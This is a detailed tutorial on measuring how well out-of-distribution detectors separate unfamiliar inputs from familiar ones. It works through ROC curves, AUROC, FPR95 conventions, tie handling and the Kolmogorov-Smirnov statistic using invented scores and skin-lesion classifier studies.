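# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors with ROC curves and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

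## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a score and a threshold

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A detector gives each input a number, its OOD score, and flags the input as OOD when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Ideally, every OOD input would score higher than every ID input. Real detectors usually fall short of that, so people who build or choose them need to measure how well the two groups of scores separate. The usual tool is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Another is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is computed from the same scores.

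Suppose a classifier trained to sort close-up photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses receives a photograph of a bare forearm. None of the diagnoses is right, but the classifier still gives one because its last step divides a total probability of 1 among the eight and leaves nothing for "none of these". Training never penalised its answers on bare forearms, so its answer depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

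Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested algorithms from 64 teams on 8,238 images. Some images showed conditions, mostly scars and inflammatory disease, that were not among the eight in the training set. On average, the top 25 algorithms gave 47.1% of these unfamiliar images a malignant diagnosis, which would have led to many needless biopsies in a clinic. The teams knew that unfamiliar conditions would appear and had a ninth label for them, but the top 25 algorithms applied it correctly about 11% of the time, roughly what guessing among nine labels would achieve.

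The nearest evidence for healthy skin comes from research on pressure ulcers. *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging* (2026) reports a test of a system that finds ulcers in photographs and grades them from stage 1 to stage 4. The system reported at least one ulcer in 269 of 1,138 images of normal skin (23.6%). Its confidence in these false stages averaged 0.804 and exceeded 0.90 for 44.1% of them. A nurse who saw only the stage and the confidence would have had little reason to doubt most of these false results.

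### What counts as out-of-distribution

The evaluator partly decides where to draw the line between ID and OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a standard benchmark for image detectors, strictly defines a distribution as OOD if some region of possible inputs and labels holds nearly all of it and practically none of the ID distribution. Its image tests separate ID from OOD by category. For a classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a photograph of an apple is OOD, but a blurry photograph of a dog is not, because "dog" is one of the ten categories.

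Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a classifier to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on photographs free of rulers, ink and colour charts, then counted lesion photographs with ink marks or colour charts as OOD. These photographs have the same possible diagnoses as the training photographs and differ only in appearance, which is a covariate shift rather than the semantic shift of a new category. Under the category rule they would be ID. A detector could do well by one rule and badly by the other, so a reported result is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were counted as OOD.

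Whether an input is OOD is a separate question from whether the classifier gets it wrong. Patients photograph their own skin from odd angles and in poor light, and Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026), in *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, argue that classifiers often misread such pictures even though an OOD detector would accept them as ordinary clinical photographs. Across six dermatology datasets, two photographs of the same case received different predictions half the time on average. A measure of the typicality of each image's internal representation did no better than chance at identifying the correctly classified images. Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore leave many errors unflagged. It would also flag some images that the classifier gets right, since a classifier may well diagnose an ink-marked lesion correctly.

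### From an input to one number

Two simple scores come straight from the classifier's own output. For K classes the network computes K raw numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline for detection. Familiar inputs tend to get a high maximum, so an OOD score has to turn it round, for example as 1 − max p_k. The other score is the predictive entropy:

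$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its largest value, ln K, when all classes are equally likely. Here are both scores for three invented outputs of a three-class classifier:

| Class probabilities | 1 − maximum probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 |

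The last two outputs have the same maximum probability, which depends only on the top class, but different entropies. In practice, the choice of score seems to matter less than this suggests. With two classes, both scores rank all inputs in the same order. With more classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the output's divergence from a uniform distribution, which equals ln K minus the entropy for K classes, and found that its detection results were highly correlated with those of the maximum probability.

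There is an obvious worry about both scores. Overconfidence on strange inputs is the problem that a detector should solve, and here the detector relies on that same confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average maximum probability of 91%. What rescues the method is that real digits usually got a higher one still, so the noise mostly ended up with the higher OOD score. The score need not be an honest probability, as long as it is higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. Sometimes that margin nearly disappears. A part-of-speech tagger that had learned from the *Wall Street Journal* gave words from weblogs an average maximum of 93%, and the score separated them from newspaper words only somewhat better than chance. (Hendrycks and Gimpel note that this weblog text is unusually close to the training data.)

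In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) identify the ideal score as the likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which compares how probable the input x is under the OOD source and under the ID source. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. But nobody knows either density for photographs of skin, so detectors use substitute scores. Anthony and colleagues compared 40 detection methods, many of which use the features inside the network rather than the classifier's output, for instance by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Nearly all such methods produce one number per input and can therefore be evaluated in the same way.

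### The standard test

To test a detector, a researcher needs a trained model, a set of ID inputs that were not used in training, and a set of OOD inputs. The detector scores every input in both sets. Networks tend to be more confident on their training examples, so using those as the ID set would make ID and OOD inputs look easier to separate than they are.

Anthony and colleagues trained their skin-lesion classifier on 25,266 images and used another 6,316 as the ID test set. Their OOD images were 8,964 photographs with colour charts and 2,358 with ink annotations. Zhang and colleagues use several OOD datasets for each classifier, and they clean them first. When the ID data is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they remove 1,203 images from one OOD dataset because the contents overlap with the ID categories. If an image labelled OOD showed a dog, which is one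 of the ten categories, a detector that correctly identified it as ID would be marked wrong. They also keep separate images for tuning a detector's settings, since earlier researchers had tuned on the test images themselves, which risked inflating their results.

The detector produces two lists of scores, one for the ID inputs and one for the OOD inputs, and the evaluation uses only these lists. It ignores which photograph got which score and whether the classifier diagnosed the ID lesions correctly, so two detectors with identical lists get the same result even if they work differently. This keeps the comparison simple, but it can hide how performance varies across OOD inputs. Anthony and colleagues found that many detectors catch red ink, which resembles the lesions, more readily than black ink. This difference isn't visible when the scores for all the ink photographs are pooled in one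 list, unless someone splits them by colour.

Fifteen invented scores are few enough to check by hand:

- ID (ten inputs): 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80
- OOD (five inputs): 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90

The lists overlap. One OOD input scores only 0.30 and one ID input reaches 0.80, so no threshold sorts all fifteen correctly.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Set the threshold t at 0.45 and flag every input whose score exceeds it. With OOD as the positive class, each input falls into one of four cells:

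| | Flagged (score > 0.45) | Not flagged (score ≤ 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 4 true positives | 1 false negative |
| ID inputs | 2 false positives | 8 true negatives |

For the skin classifier, the false negative would be a bare forearm that goes on to receive a diagnosis, and the false positives would be ordinary lesion photographs that a doctor has to look at for no good reason. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs flagged:

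$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8 \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{2}{10} = 0.2$$

Each rate is computed within its own group, so neither depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs. Accuracy does depend on that ratio, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against using it. If one photograph in a hundred had no lesion, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

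The ID input that scores exactly 0.45 is not flagged because the rule flags only scores above the threshold. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*. Zhang and colleagues also flag scores equal to the threshold, which would raise the FPR here to 0.3. The choice hardly matters when there are thousands of distinct scores. The direction of the score matters a great deal. Anthony and colleagues define theirs so that a higher value means more likely ID, and using such scores in a formula written for the opposite convention will make a good detector look terrible unless they are first multiplied by −1.

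The same two rates follow from the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of each list. For n scores s₁ to s_n, the ECDF at t is the share of scores at or below t:

$$F(t) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \le t\}}{n}$$

As t rises, F climbs from 0 to 1 in steps. In the example, F_ID goes up by 0.1 at each ID score, and by 0.2 at 0.30, where two inputs tie. F_OOD has only five scores to climb through and goes up by 0.2 at each. Whatever lies above the threshold is flagged, so

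$$\text{TPR}(t) = 1 - F_{OOD}(t) \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = 1 - F_{ID}(t)$$

At 0.45, F_ID is 0.8 and F_OOD is 0.2, which gives back the TPR of 0.8 and the FPR of 0.2. (That F_ID and the TPR are both 0.8 is a coincidence of these numbers.)

A different threshold gives a different pair of rates. At 0.80 the detector flags no ID inputs, but it catches only two of the five OOD inputs. Anyone running the detector must settle on one threshold, and Novello and colleagues describe the common method of choosing the threshold that flags a fixed share of ID inputs, say 5%. This method is convenient because it needs only ID scores, and the people running a system usually have plenty of ID data but cannot know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

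Benchmarks are not designed for a particular clinic whose needs would determine the threshold. Zhang and colleagues report the AUROC, FPR95 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%. In 2026, Paplhám and colleagues still describe AUROC as the standard metric, alongside FPR95. The KS statistic, the largest gap between the two ECDFs, is more common in credit scoring, where lenders use it to judge how well a score separates borrowers who repay from those who default.

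## Building the ROC curve and measuring its area

An ROC curve shows the TPR and FPR at every threshold, so we don't have to choose a single one. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War, which is why its name includes "receiver", and it later became a common way to judge medical tests. To draw the curve, we pool the ID and OOD scores, sort them from highest to lowest, and start with a threshold above the highest score, where the detector flags nothing. We then lower the threshold past one distinct score at a time. Each threshold gives a point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis, and we join the points with straight lines.

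The fifteen invented scores take 13 distinct values, so the curve has 14 points:

| Threshold t | Newly flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 (OOD) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 (OOD) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 (ID) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 (OOD) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 (ID) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 (OOD) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 (ID) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 (two ID, one OOD) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
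| 0.20 | 0.25 (ID) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 (ID) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 (ID) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 (ID) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.00 | 0.05 (ID) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each OOD score moves the curve up by 1/5, and each ID score moves it right by 1/10. At 0.30, two ID inputs and one OOD input tie, so the curve moves diagonally. A perfect detector's curve would go straight up the left edge to a TPR of 1 before moving right. If the score were unrelated to whether an input is ID or OOD, the curve would roughly follow the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where TPR equals FPR. A point's height above that diagonal is the gap J(t) used to compute the KS statistic.

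### Two ways to compute the area

The AUROC is the area under this curve. One way to get it is the trapezoidal rule: cut the area into vertical slices wherever the FPR changes, and multiply each slice's width by its average height. Between FPRs of 0 and 0.1 the curve's height is 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.8. Between 0.3 and 0.5 it rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and after that it stays at 1.0:

$$0.1(0.4) + 0.1(0.6) + 0.1(0.8) + 0.2\left(\frac{0.8+1.0}{2}\right) + 0.5(1.0) = 0.86$$

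The other way doesn't need the curve. Compare every OOD input with every ID input, which makes 5 × 10 = 50 pairs, and give each pair 1 point if the OOD input has the higher score, half a point for a tie, and 0 otherwise. The OOD inputs at 0.90 and 0.85 outscore all ten ID inputs. The one at 0.70 outscores nine and the one at 0.55 outscores eight. The one at 0.30 outscores five and ties with two, which is worth 6 points. The total is 43 out of 50, or 0.86 again. As a formula, with 𝟙 equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't:

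$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{OOD}\,n_{ID}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{OOD}} \sum_{j=1}^{n_{ID}} \left[ \mathbb{1}(s_i^{OOD} > s_j^{ID}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(s_i^{OOD} = s_j^{ID}) \right]$$

The two methods agree because each ID input adds one vertical strip to the area. The strip is 1/10 wide, and its height is the share of OOD inputs that score higher than that ID input. For the ID input at 0.80, two of the five OOD inputs score higher, so the height is 0.4. Adding up the strips therefore gives the fraction of pairs in which the OOD input scores higher. Where scores tie, the curve runs diagonally and cuts the rectangle for the tied pairs in half, so each tied pair counts as half a point.

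Counting pairs gets slow with real data. The ImageNet benchmark that Zhang and colleagues describe has 45,000 ID test images, and one of its OOD datasets has 49,000, so there are about 2.2 billion pairs. Ranks give the same answer after a single sort. Number all the scores from lowest to highest, give tied scores the average of their positions, and let R be the sum of the OOD inputs' ranks:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R - n_{OOD}(n_{OOD}+1)/2}{n_{OOD}\,n_{ID}}$$

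In the example, the OOD ranks are 7, 10, 12, 14 and 15, which add up to 58. Subtracting 15, the part of the sum that comes from the OOD inputs' positions among themselves, leaves 43.

### When scores tie

Some programs step through the inputs one at a time without grouping equal scores. Such a program has to put the three inputs at 0.30 in some order, perhaps the order in which the file lists them. If the OOD input comes first, it gets full credit for both ties and the AUROC is 44/50 = 0.88. If it comes last, the same detector has an AUROC of 42/50 = 0.84.

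Real detectors can produce far more ties than this. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports that storing logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space made the maximum softmax probability much worse at ranking inputs, because the softmax rounded many of the highest probabilities to exactly 1. The problem persisted at the usual 32-bit precision. A 32-bit number cannot distinguish 0.99999999 from 1, so once the top logit leads the others by about 17, the maximum probability becomes 1 and an OOD score of 1 − max p_k becomes 0.

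The rounding affects confident networks most. On CIFAR-10, it affected 82% of a vision transformer's outputs at 32 bits and 2% at 64 bits, and the AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.949. (A vision transformer is a large, accurate type of image classifier.) For a smaller convolutional network, the rounding affected only 1.5% of outputs at 32 bits. These AUROCs measure how well the score separates the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, not OOD detection, but Jaeger and colleagues warn that the same error affects published OOD results that use this score with vision transformers.

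Suppose half of the ID inputs and a fifth of the OOD inputs have an OOD score of 0. Then a tenth of all pairs tie, and careless tie-breaking could move the AUROC by 0.05 in either direction. Counting each tie as one half makes the result reproducible, but it can't recover the order lost to rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a constant (temperature scaling) before applying the softmax. The 64-bit conversion seems better for comparing detectors, because temperature scaling can also reorder inputs that never tied. For example, the output (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) has a higher maximum than (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), but dividing the logits by 2 changes the maxima to 0.41 and 0.45, which reverses their order.

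### What an AUROC value means

The pair count means that the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists, with abnormal and normal scans in place of OOD and ID inputs. If a reader is shown pairs of scans, one of each kind, and asked which is abnormal, the area is the share of pairs the reader would get right.

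Hanley and McNeil checked the equivalence on one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal. Counting pairs gave 0.893, the same as the area from the trapezoidal rule. The reader used a five-point scale, so 310 of the 2,958 pairs tied. Counting every tie as wrong would have given 0.84, and counting every tie as right would have given 0.95. A smooth curve that assumed two Gaussian distributions had an area of 0.911, and they attributed the difference to the coarse rating scale. The pair interpretation requires no assumption about the shape of either distribution.

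AUROC is different from accuracy. The detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.86, but its highest accuracy at any threshold is 80% (12 of the 15 inputs), reached at a threshold of 0.45.

An AUROC of 0.5 means that an OOD input is as likely to score below an ID input as above it. Random scores would give the same value on average, but the ID and OOD scores can still have different distributions. If the ID scores are 0.4 and 0.6 and the OOD scores are 0.1 and 0.9, the AUROC is 0.5 even though every OOD score lies outside the ID range.

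An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to get lower scores than ID inputs. The most likely cause is a sign error. Multiplying every score in the example by −1 would change the AUROC from 0.86 to 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. A correctly implemented detector can also have an AUROC below 0.5 if it rates the OOD inputs as more typical than the ID inputs. Reversing its scores would then raise the AUROC above 0.5, but the researcher would be using the test labels to choose the direction, and the reversed scores might fail on OOD inputs from another source.

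The ratio of ID to OOD inputs has no effect on the AUROC. If every ID score appeared a hundred times, there would be 5,000 pairs and the detector would rank 4,300 of them correctly, so the AUROC would still be 0.86. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection for graph data, treats this as a drawback when OOD inputs are rare, because the AUROC can then make a detector look better than it is.

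Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change the AUROC either. Taking logarithms or doubling every score preserves the order of the inputs, and the AUROC depends only on that order. The function must be the same for every input, because rescaling the ID and OOD scores separately to run from 0 to 1 could change the order between the two groups. It must also be *strictly* increasing. Truncating the example's scores to one decimal place makes the OOD input at 0.85 tie with the ID input at 0.80, and the AUROC falls to 0.85.

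### FPR95 and the choice of positive class

FPR95 describes a single point on the curve. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, calculates it as the share of normal scores above the largest threshold that still catches at least 95% of the anomalous scores. With five OOD inputs, the TPR moves in steps of 0.2, so catching at least 95% means catching all five. The threshold must therefore be just below 0.30. Five of the ten ID inputs score above that, so FPR95 is 0.5.

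The FPR95 here depends heavily on one hard input, the OOD input at 0.30. If it had scored 0.50, FPR95 would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, while the AUROC would rise only from 0.86 to 0.90. In a large test no single input has this much influence, but the lowest-scoring OOD inputs still set the threshold. Even so, the two measures often lead to the same choice of detector. In *OOD-RL-Bench* they agreed for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, and for the ninth the detector with the better FPR95 had the worse AUROC.

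So far OOD has been the positive class. Many researchers make ID the positive class instead, which changes what FPR95 measures. The TPR becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the FPR becomes the share of OOD inputs that it accepts by mistake. In the example, accepting at least 95% of the ID inputs means accepting all ten, which puts the threshold at 0.80. The detector then also accepts three of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 60%.

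| | OOD positive | ID positive |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold must | flag at least 95% of OOD inputs | accept at least 95% of ID inputs |
| FPR95 is the share of | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs accepted |
| Threshold in the example | just below 0.30 | 0.80 |
| FPR95 in the example | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| AUROC in the example | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Swapping the labels and reversing the direction of the score together leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the OOD input in a pair has the higher OOD score, the ID input has the higher ID score, so the total is still 43 points. Changing only one of them gives an AUROC of 0.14.

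Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers made ID positive, others made OOD positive, and some never mentioned the choice. As a result, researchers were publishing two different metrics under the name FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper as precedent for making OOD positive in OpenOOD v1.5, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list that paper among those that make ID positive.

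More recent papers still differ on which class is positive. *OOD-RL-Bench*, *What Information Matters?* and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treat OOD as positive, as OpenOOD v1.5 does, so their false positives are ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) treat ID as positive. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a practice that matches this second convention, setting the threshold so that the detector accepts, for example, 95% of ID data. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines FPR95 as the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%, which fits either convention.

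A reader who assumes the wrong positive class will misread the results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an average FPR95 of 66.5% for 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD datasets. The paper treats ID as positive, so the figure means that, on average, a detector accepts about two thirds of OOD images as ID when it rejects 5% of ID images. If OOD were positive, the same figure would mean that a detector wrongly flags about two thirds of ID images when it catches 95% of OOD images.

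The two conventions are easy to mix up. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, proposes a stricter FPR99, arguing that rejecting 5% of good data is usually unacceptable in practice. That argument works if ID is positive. But the paper takes its 22 detection methods from the OpenOOD benchmark, and under the convention of OpenOOD v1.5, a TPR of 95% means missing 5% of the *OOD* data, while the FPR95 itself is the share of good data rejected. Anyone comparing results across papers should check the evaluation code as well as the text, and anyone publishing results can avoid the confusion by stating which inputs the 95% refers to.

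Both versions of FPR95 are reasonable. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. With ID as the positive class, it is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. The ID-positive version is closer to the common practice of setting the threshold from ID scores alone.

The ROC curve can also show weaknesses that are hard to see from a fairly high AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. ODIN's AUROC was 0.899 when the OOD images were photographs of house numbers. But at the threshold that flagged 5% of ID images as OOD, it missed 51% of the house numbers.

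### The best attainable curve

The likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) is the ideal score because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score's ROC curve rises above its curve at any point. It therefore has the best possible AUROC and FPR95, as Paplhám and colleagues note. This holds whichever class is treated as positive.

The reasoning resembles shopping on a budget. Flagging a kind of input "costs" its share of the ID data, because those inputs become false alarms, and "buys" its share of the OOD data. To catch the most OOD inputs for a given FPR, flag the kinds with the best ratio of OOD share to ID share first. Suppose that there are only three kinds of image:

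| Kind of image | Share of ID images | Share of OOD images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

A detector that gives higher scores to images that are rarer in the training data would flag C first, then B, then A, for an AUROC of 0.785. Ranking by the likelihood ratio puts B ahead of C, because B is much more common among the OOD images, and raises the AUROC to 0.815. No detector can do better on this test, since all three kinds of image occur in both sources. A low AUROC can therefore result from a hard test as well as a poor detector.

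The ratio also depends on the OOD dataset. If the OOD images were mostly of kind C, it would be right to flag C first. A detector that is optimal against one OOD dataset may therefore be far from optimal against another.

The ratio doesn't depend on the classifier's task, but a classifier's uncertainty partly reflects how ambiguous the correct label is, so an ordinary photograph of a mole that fits either of two diagnoses may get a high entropy even though it is plainly ID. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images, once by how well they detected OOD inputs and once by how well they found inputs where the classifier's expected error exceeded the unavoidable minimum. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the OOD images resembled the training images and 0.04 when they were very different.

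## Computing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest vertical gap between the ECDFs of the ID and OOD scores. Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed it in the 1930s for a significance test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, but it also works as a measure of how far apart two lists of scores are. D is 0 if the two ECDFs coincide and 1 if some threshold separates all the ID scores from all the OOD scores.

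The gap at a threshold t is

$$J(t) = F_{ID}(t) - F_{OOD}(t)$$

and the statistic has two versions:

$$D = \max_t |J(t)| \qquad D^+ = \max_t J(t)$$

J(t) is positive when a larger share of ID scores than of OOD scores lies at or below t, as should happen if OOD inputs score higher. D is the largest gap in either direction, while the signed KS statistic, D+, is the largest gap in the expected direction only. D+ is never negative because both ECDFs equal 1 at the highest score, so the gap there is 0.

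### Stepping through the scores

Neither ECDF changes between one observed score and the next, so we only have to check the gap at the scores themselves. Merge the two lists, remembering which group each score came from, and sort them from lowest to highest. Then go through the distinct values one at a time, update both ECDFs, and keep the largest gap and its threshold:

```
n, m = number of ID scores, number of OOD scores
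sort all scores together, keeping each score's group
a, b = 0, 0            # ID and OOD scores at or below t
D, D_plus, best_t = 0, 0, none
for each distinct score t, lowest first:
    a = a + number of ID scores equal to t
    b = b + number of OOD scores equal to t
    J = a/n - b/m
    D = max(D, |J|)
    if J > D_plus:
        D_plus, best_t = J, t
```

The fifteen invented scores give this table:

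| Threshold t | Scores at t | F_ID | F_OOD | J(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | one ID | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | one ID | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | one ID | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | one ID | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | one ID | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | two ID, one OOD | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **0.45** | one ID | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.6** |
| 0.55 | one OOD | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | one ID | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
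| 0.70 | one OOD | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.80 | one ID | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.85 | one OOD | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | one OOD | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gap peaks at 0.6 when the threshold is 0.45. It is never negative, so D and D+ are both 0.6. The next score is 0.55, so every threshold from 0.45 up to but not including 0.55 gives the same gap.

With n ID scores and m OOD scores, the sort takes O((n+m) log(n+m)) steps and the pass through the sorted list takes O(n+m). For the ImageNet test described earlier, the sort needs roughly 1.6 million comparisons, far fewer than comparing every ID score with every OOD score would. The same sorted list gives the ranks for the AUROC, so computing both measures takes little more time than computing one.

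In Python, SciPy's `ks_2samp` returns D by default. It returns D+ when given the ID scores, then the OOD scores, and `alternative="greater"`. The option's name is confusing because "greater" refers to the first group's ECDF, and a group with a higher ECDF has lower scores.

### Ties can inflate the result

A program that doesn't group equal scores can get both D and the AUROC wrong. If it processes the two ID inputs at 0.30 before the OOD input tied with them, it raises F_ID to 0.7 while F_OOD is still 0 and reports a maximum gap of 0.7. No threshold can produce this gap, because a threshold low enough to flag the OOD input at 0.30 also flags the two ID inputs. If the program processes the OOD input first, the intermediate gap is 0.3 and the final D is correct, so the bug can go unnoticed until someone reorders the file.

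This mistake can raise D but never lower it, since the program still computes every correct gap. In the worst case, a detector gives every input the same score. Its true D is 0, but counting all the ID inputs before any OOD input gives 1. Smaller errors are quite plausible when scores are rounded. In the earlier example, where half of the ID inputs and a fifth of the OOD inputs had a score of 0, the true gap at 0 is 0.3, but a program with this mistake could record 0.5.

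### The greatest height above the diagonal

The gap between the ECDFs is also the difference between the two rates on the ROC curve:

$$\text{TPR}(t) - \text{FPR}(t) = [1 - F_{OOD}(t)] - [1 - F_{ID}(t)] = J(t)$$

D+ is therefore the curve's greatest height above the diagonal, which in the example is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It equals the largest value of TPR minus FPR in a table of ROC points. The straight lines between the points can't increase this value, because a line's greatest height above the diagonal is always at one of its ends. The false gap of 0.7 corresponds to the point with an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 1.0, which lies above the sloping segment that the tied scores produce.

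Adeodato and Melo (2016), in *On the equivalence between Kolmogorov-Smirnov and ROC curve metrics for binary classification*, credit Krzanowski and Hand with proving this equivalence. In Adeodato and Melo's example, a classifier ranks nine cases, three of which are targets. The KS statistic is 0.5, reached after the sixth case, when all three targets and three of the six other cases have appeared. They also warn that the distance from the curve to the diagonal must be measured vertically. The perpendicular distance is smaller by a factor of √2, which would turn the 0.6 in our example into 0.42.

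In medicine, J is known as the Youden index, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had published the formula in 1884. Doctors usually write it as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where sensitivity is the TPR and specificity is 1 − FPR. Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, use the name for the maximum over all thresholds, which is D+, and note that it is equivalent to the KS distance. They consider it an advantage that the index, unlike the AUROC, comes with a threshold for diagnosing patients. Adeodato and Melo see the statistic's focus on a single threshold as a limitation, because that threshold rarely fits what a business needs.

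### Detection accuracy in older papers

Some OOD papers from 2017 and 2018 report a "detection accuracy", which is D+ on a different scale. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) lists it with the AUROC as a metric that needs no fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues used it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) to evaluate the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class in the training data.

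Detection accuracy is the best accuracy over all thresholds when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. With half of the inputs from each group, the accuracy at threshold t is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR}(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 - \text{FPR}(t)] = \frac{1 + J(t)}{2}$$

so the best accuracy is (1 + D+)/2. In the example, this is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

The equal weighting matters even in this small example. If we count inputs, the detector gets 12 of the 15 right at each of the thresholds 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. At the higher thresholds it makes fewer mistakes on the ten ID inputs and more on the five OOD inputs. Weighting the groups equally gives accuracies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, so 0.45 is the best of the three.

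To convert a published detection accuracy, double it and subtract 1. *E-ADDA* (2022) repeats three accuracies from the comparison by Lee and colleagues:

| Detector | Detection accuracy | D+ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.06% | 0.701 |
| ODIN | 91.08% | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.75% | 0.915 |

A useless detector has a detection accuracy of 50% and a D+ of 0, so the three detectors look closer together in accuracy than in D+. Their ranking does not hold in general. In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) tested detectors on photographs of German speed-limit signs. The KS distance between correctly classified ID images and OOD images was 0.78 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.50 for the Mahalanobis detector.

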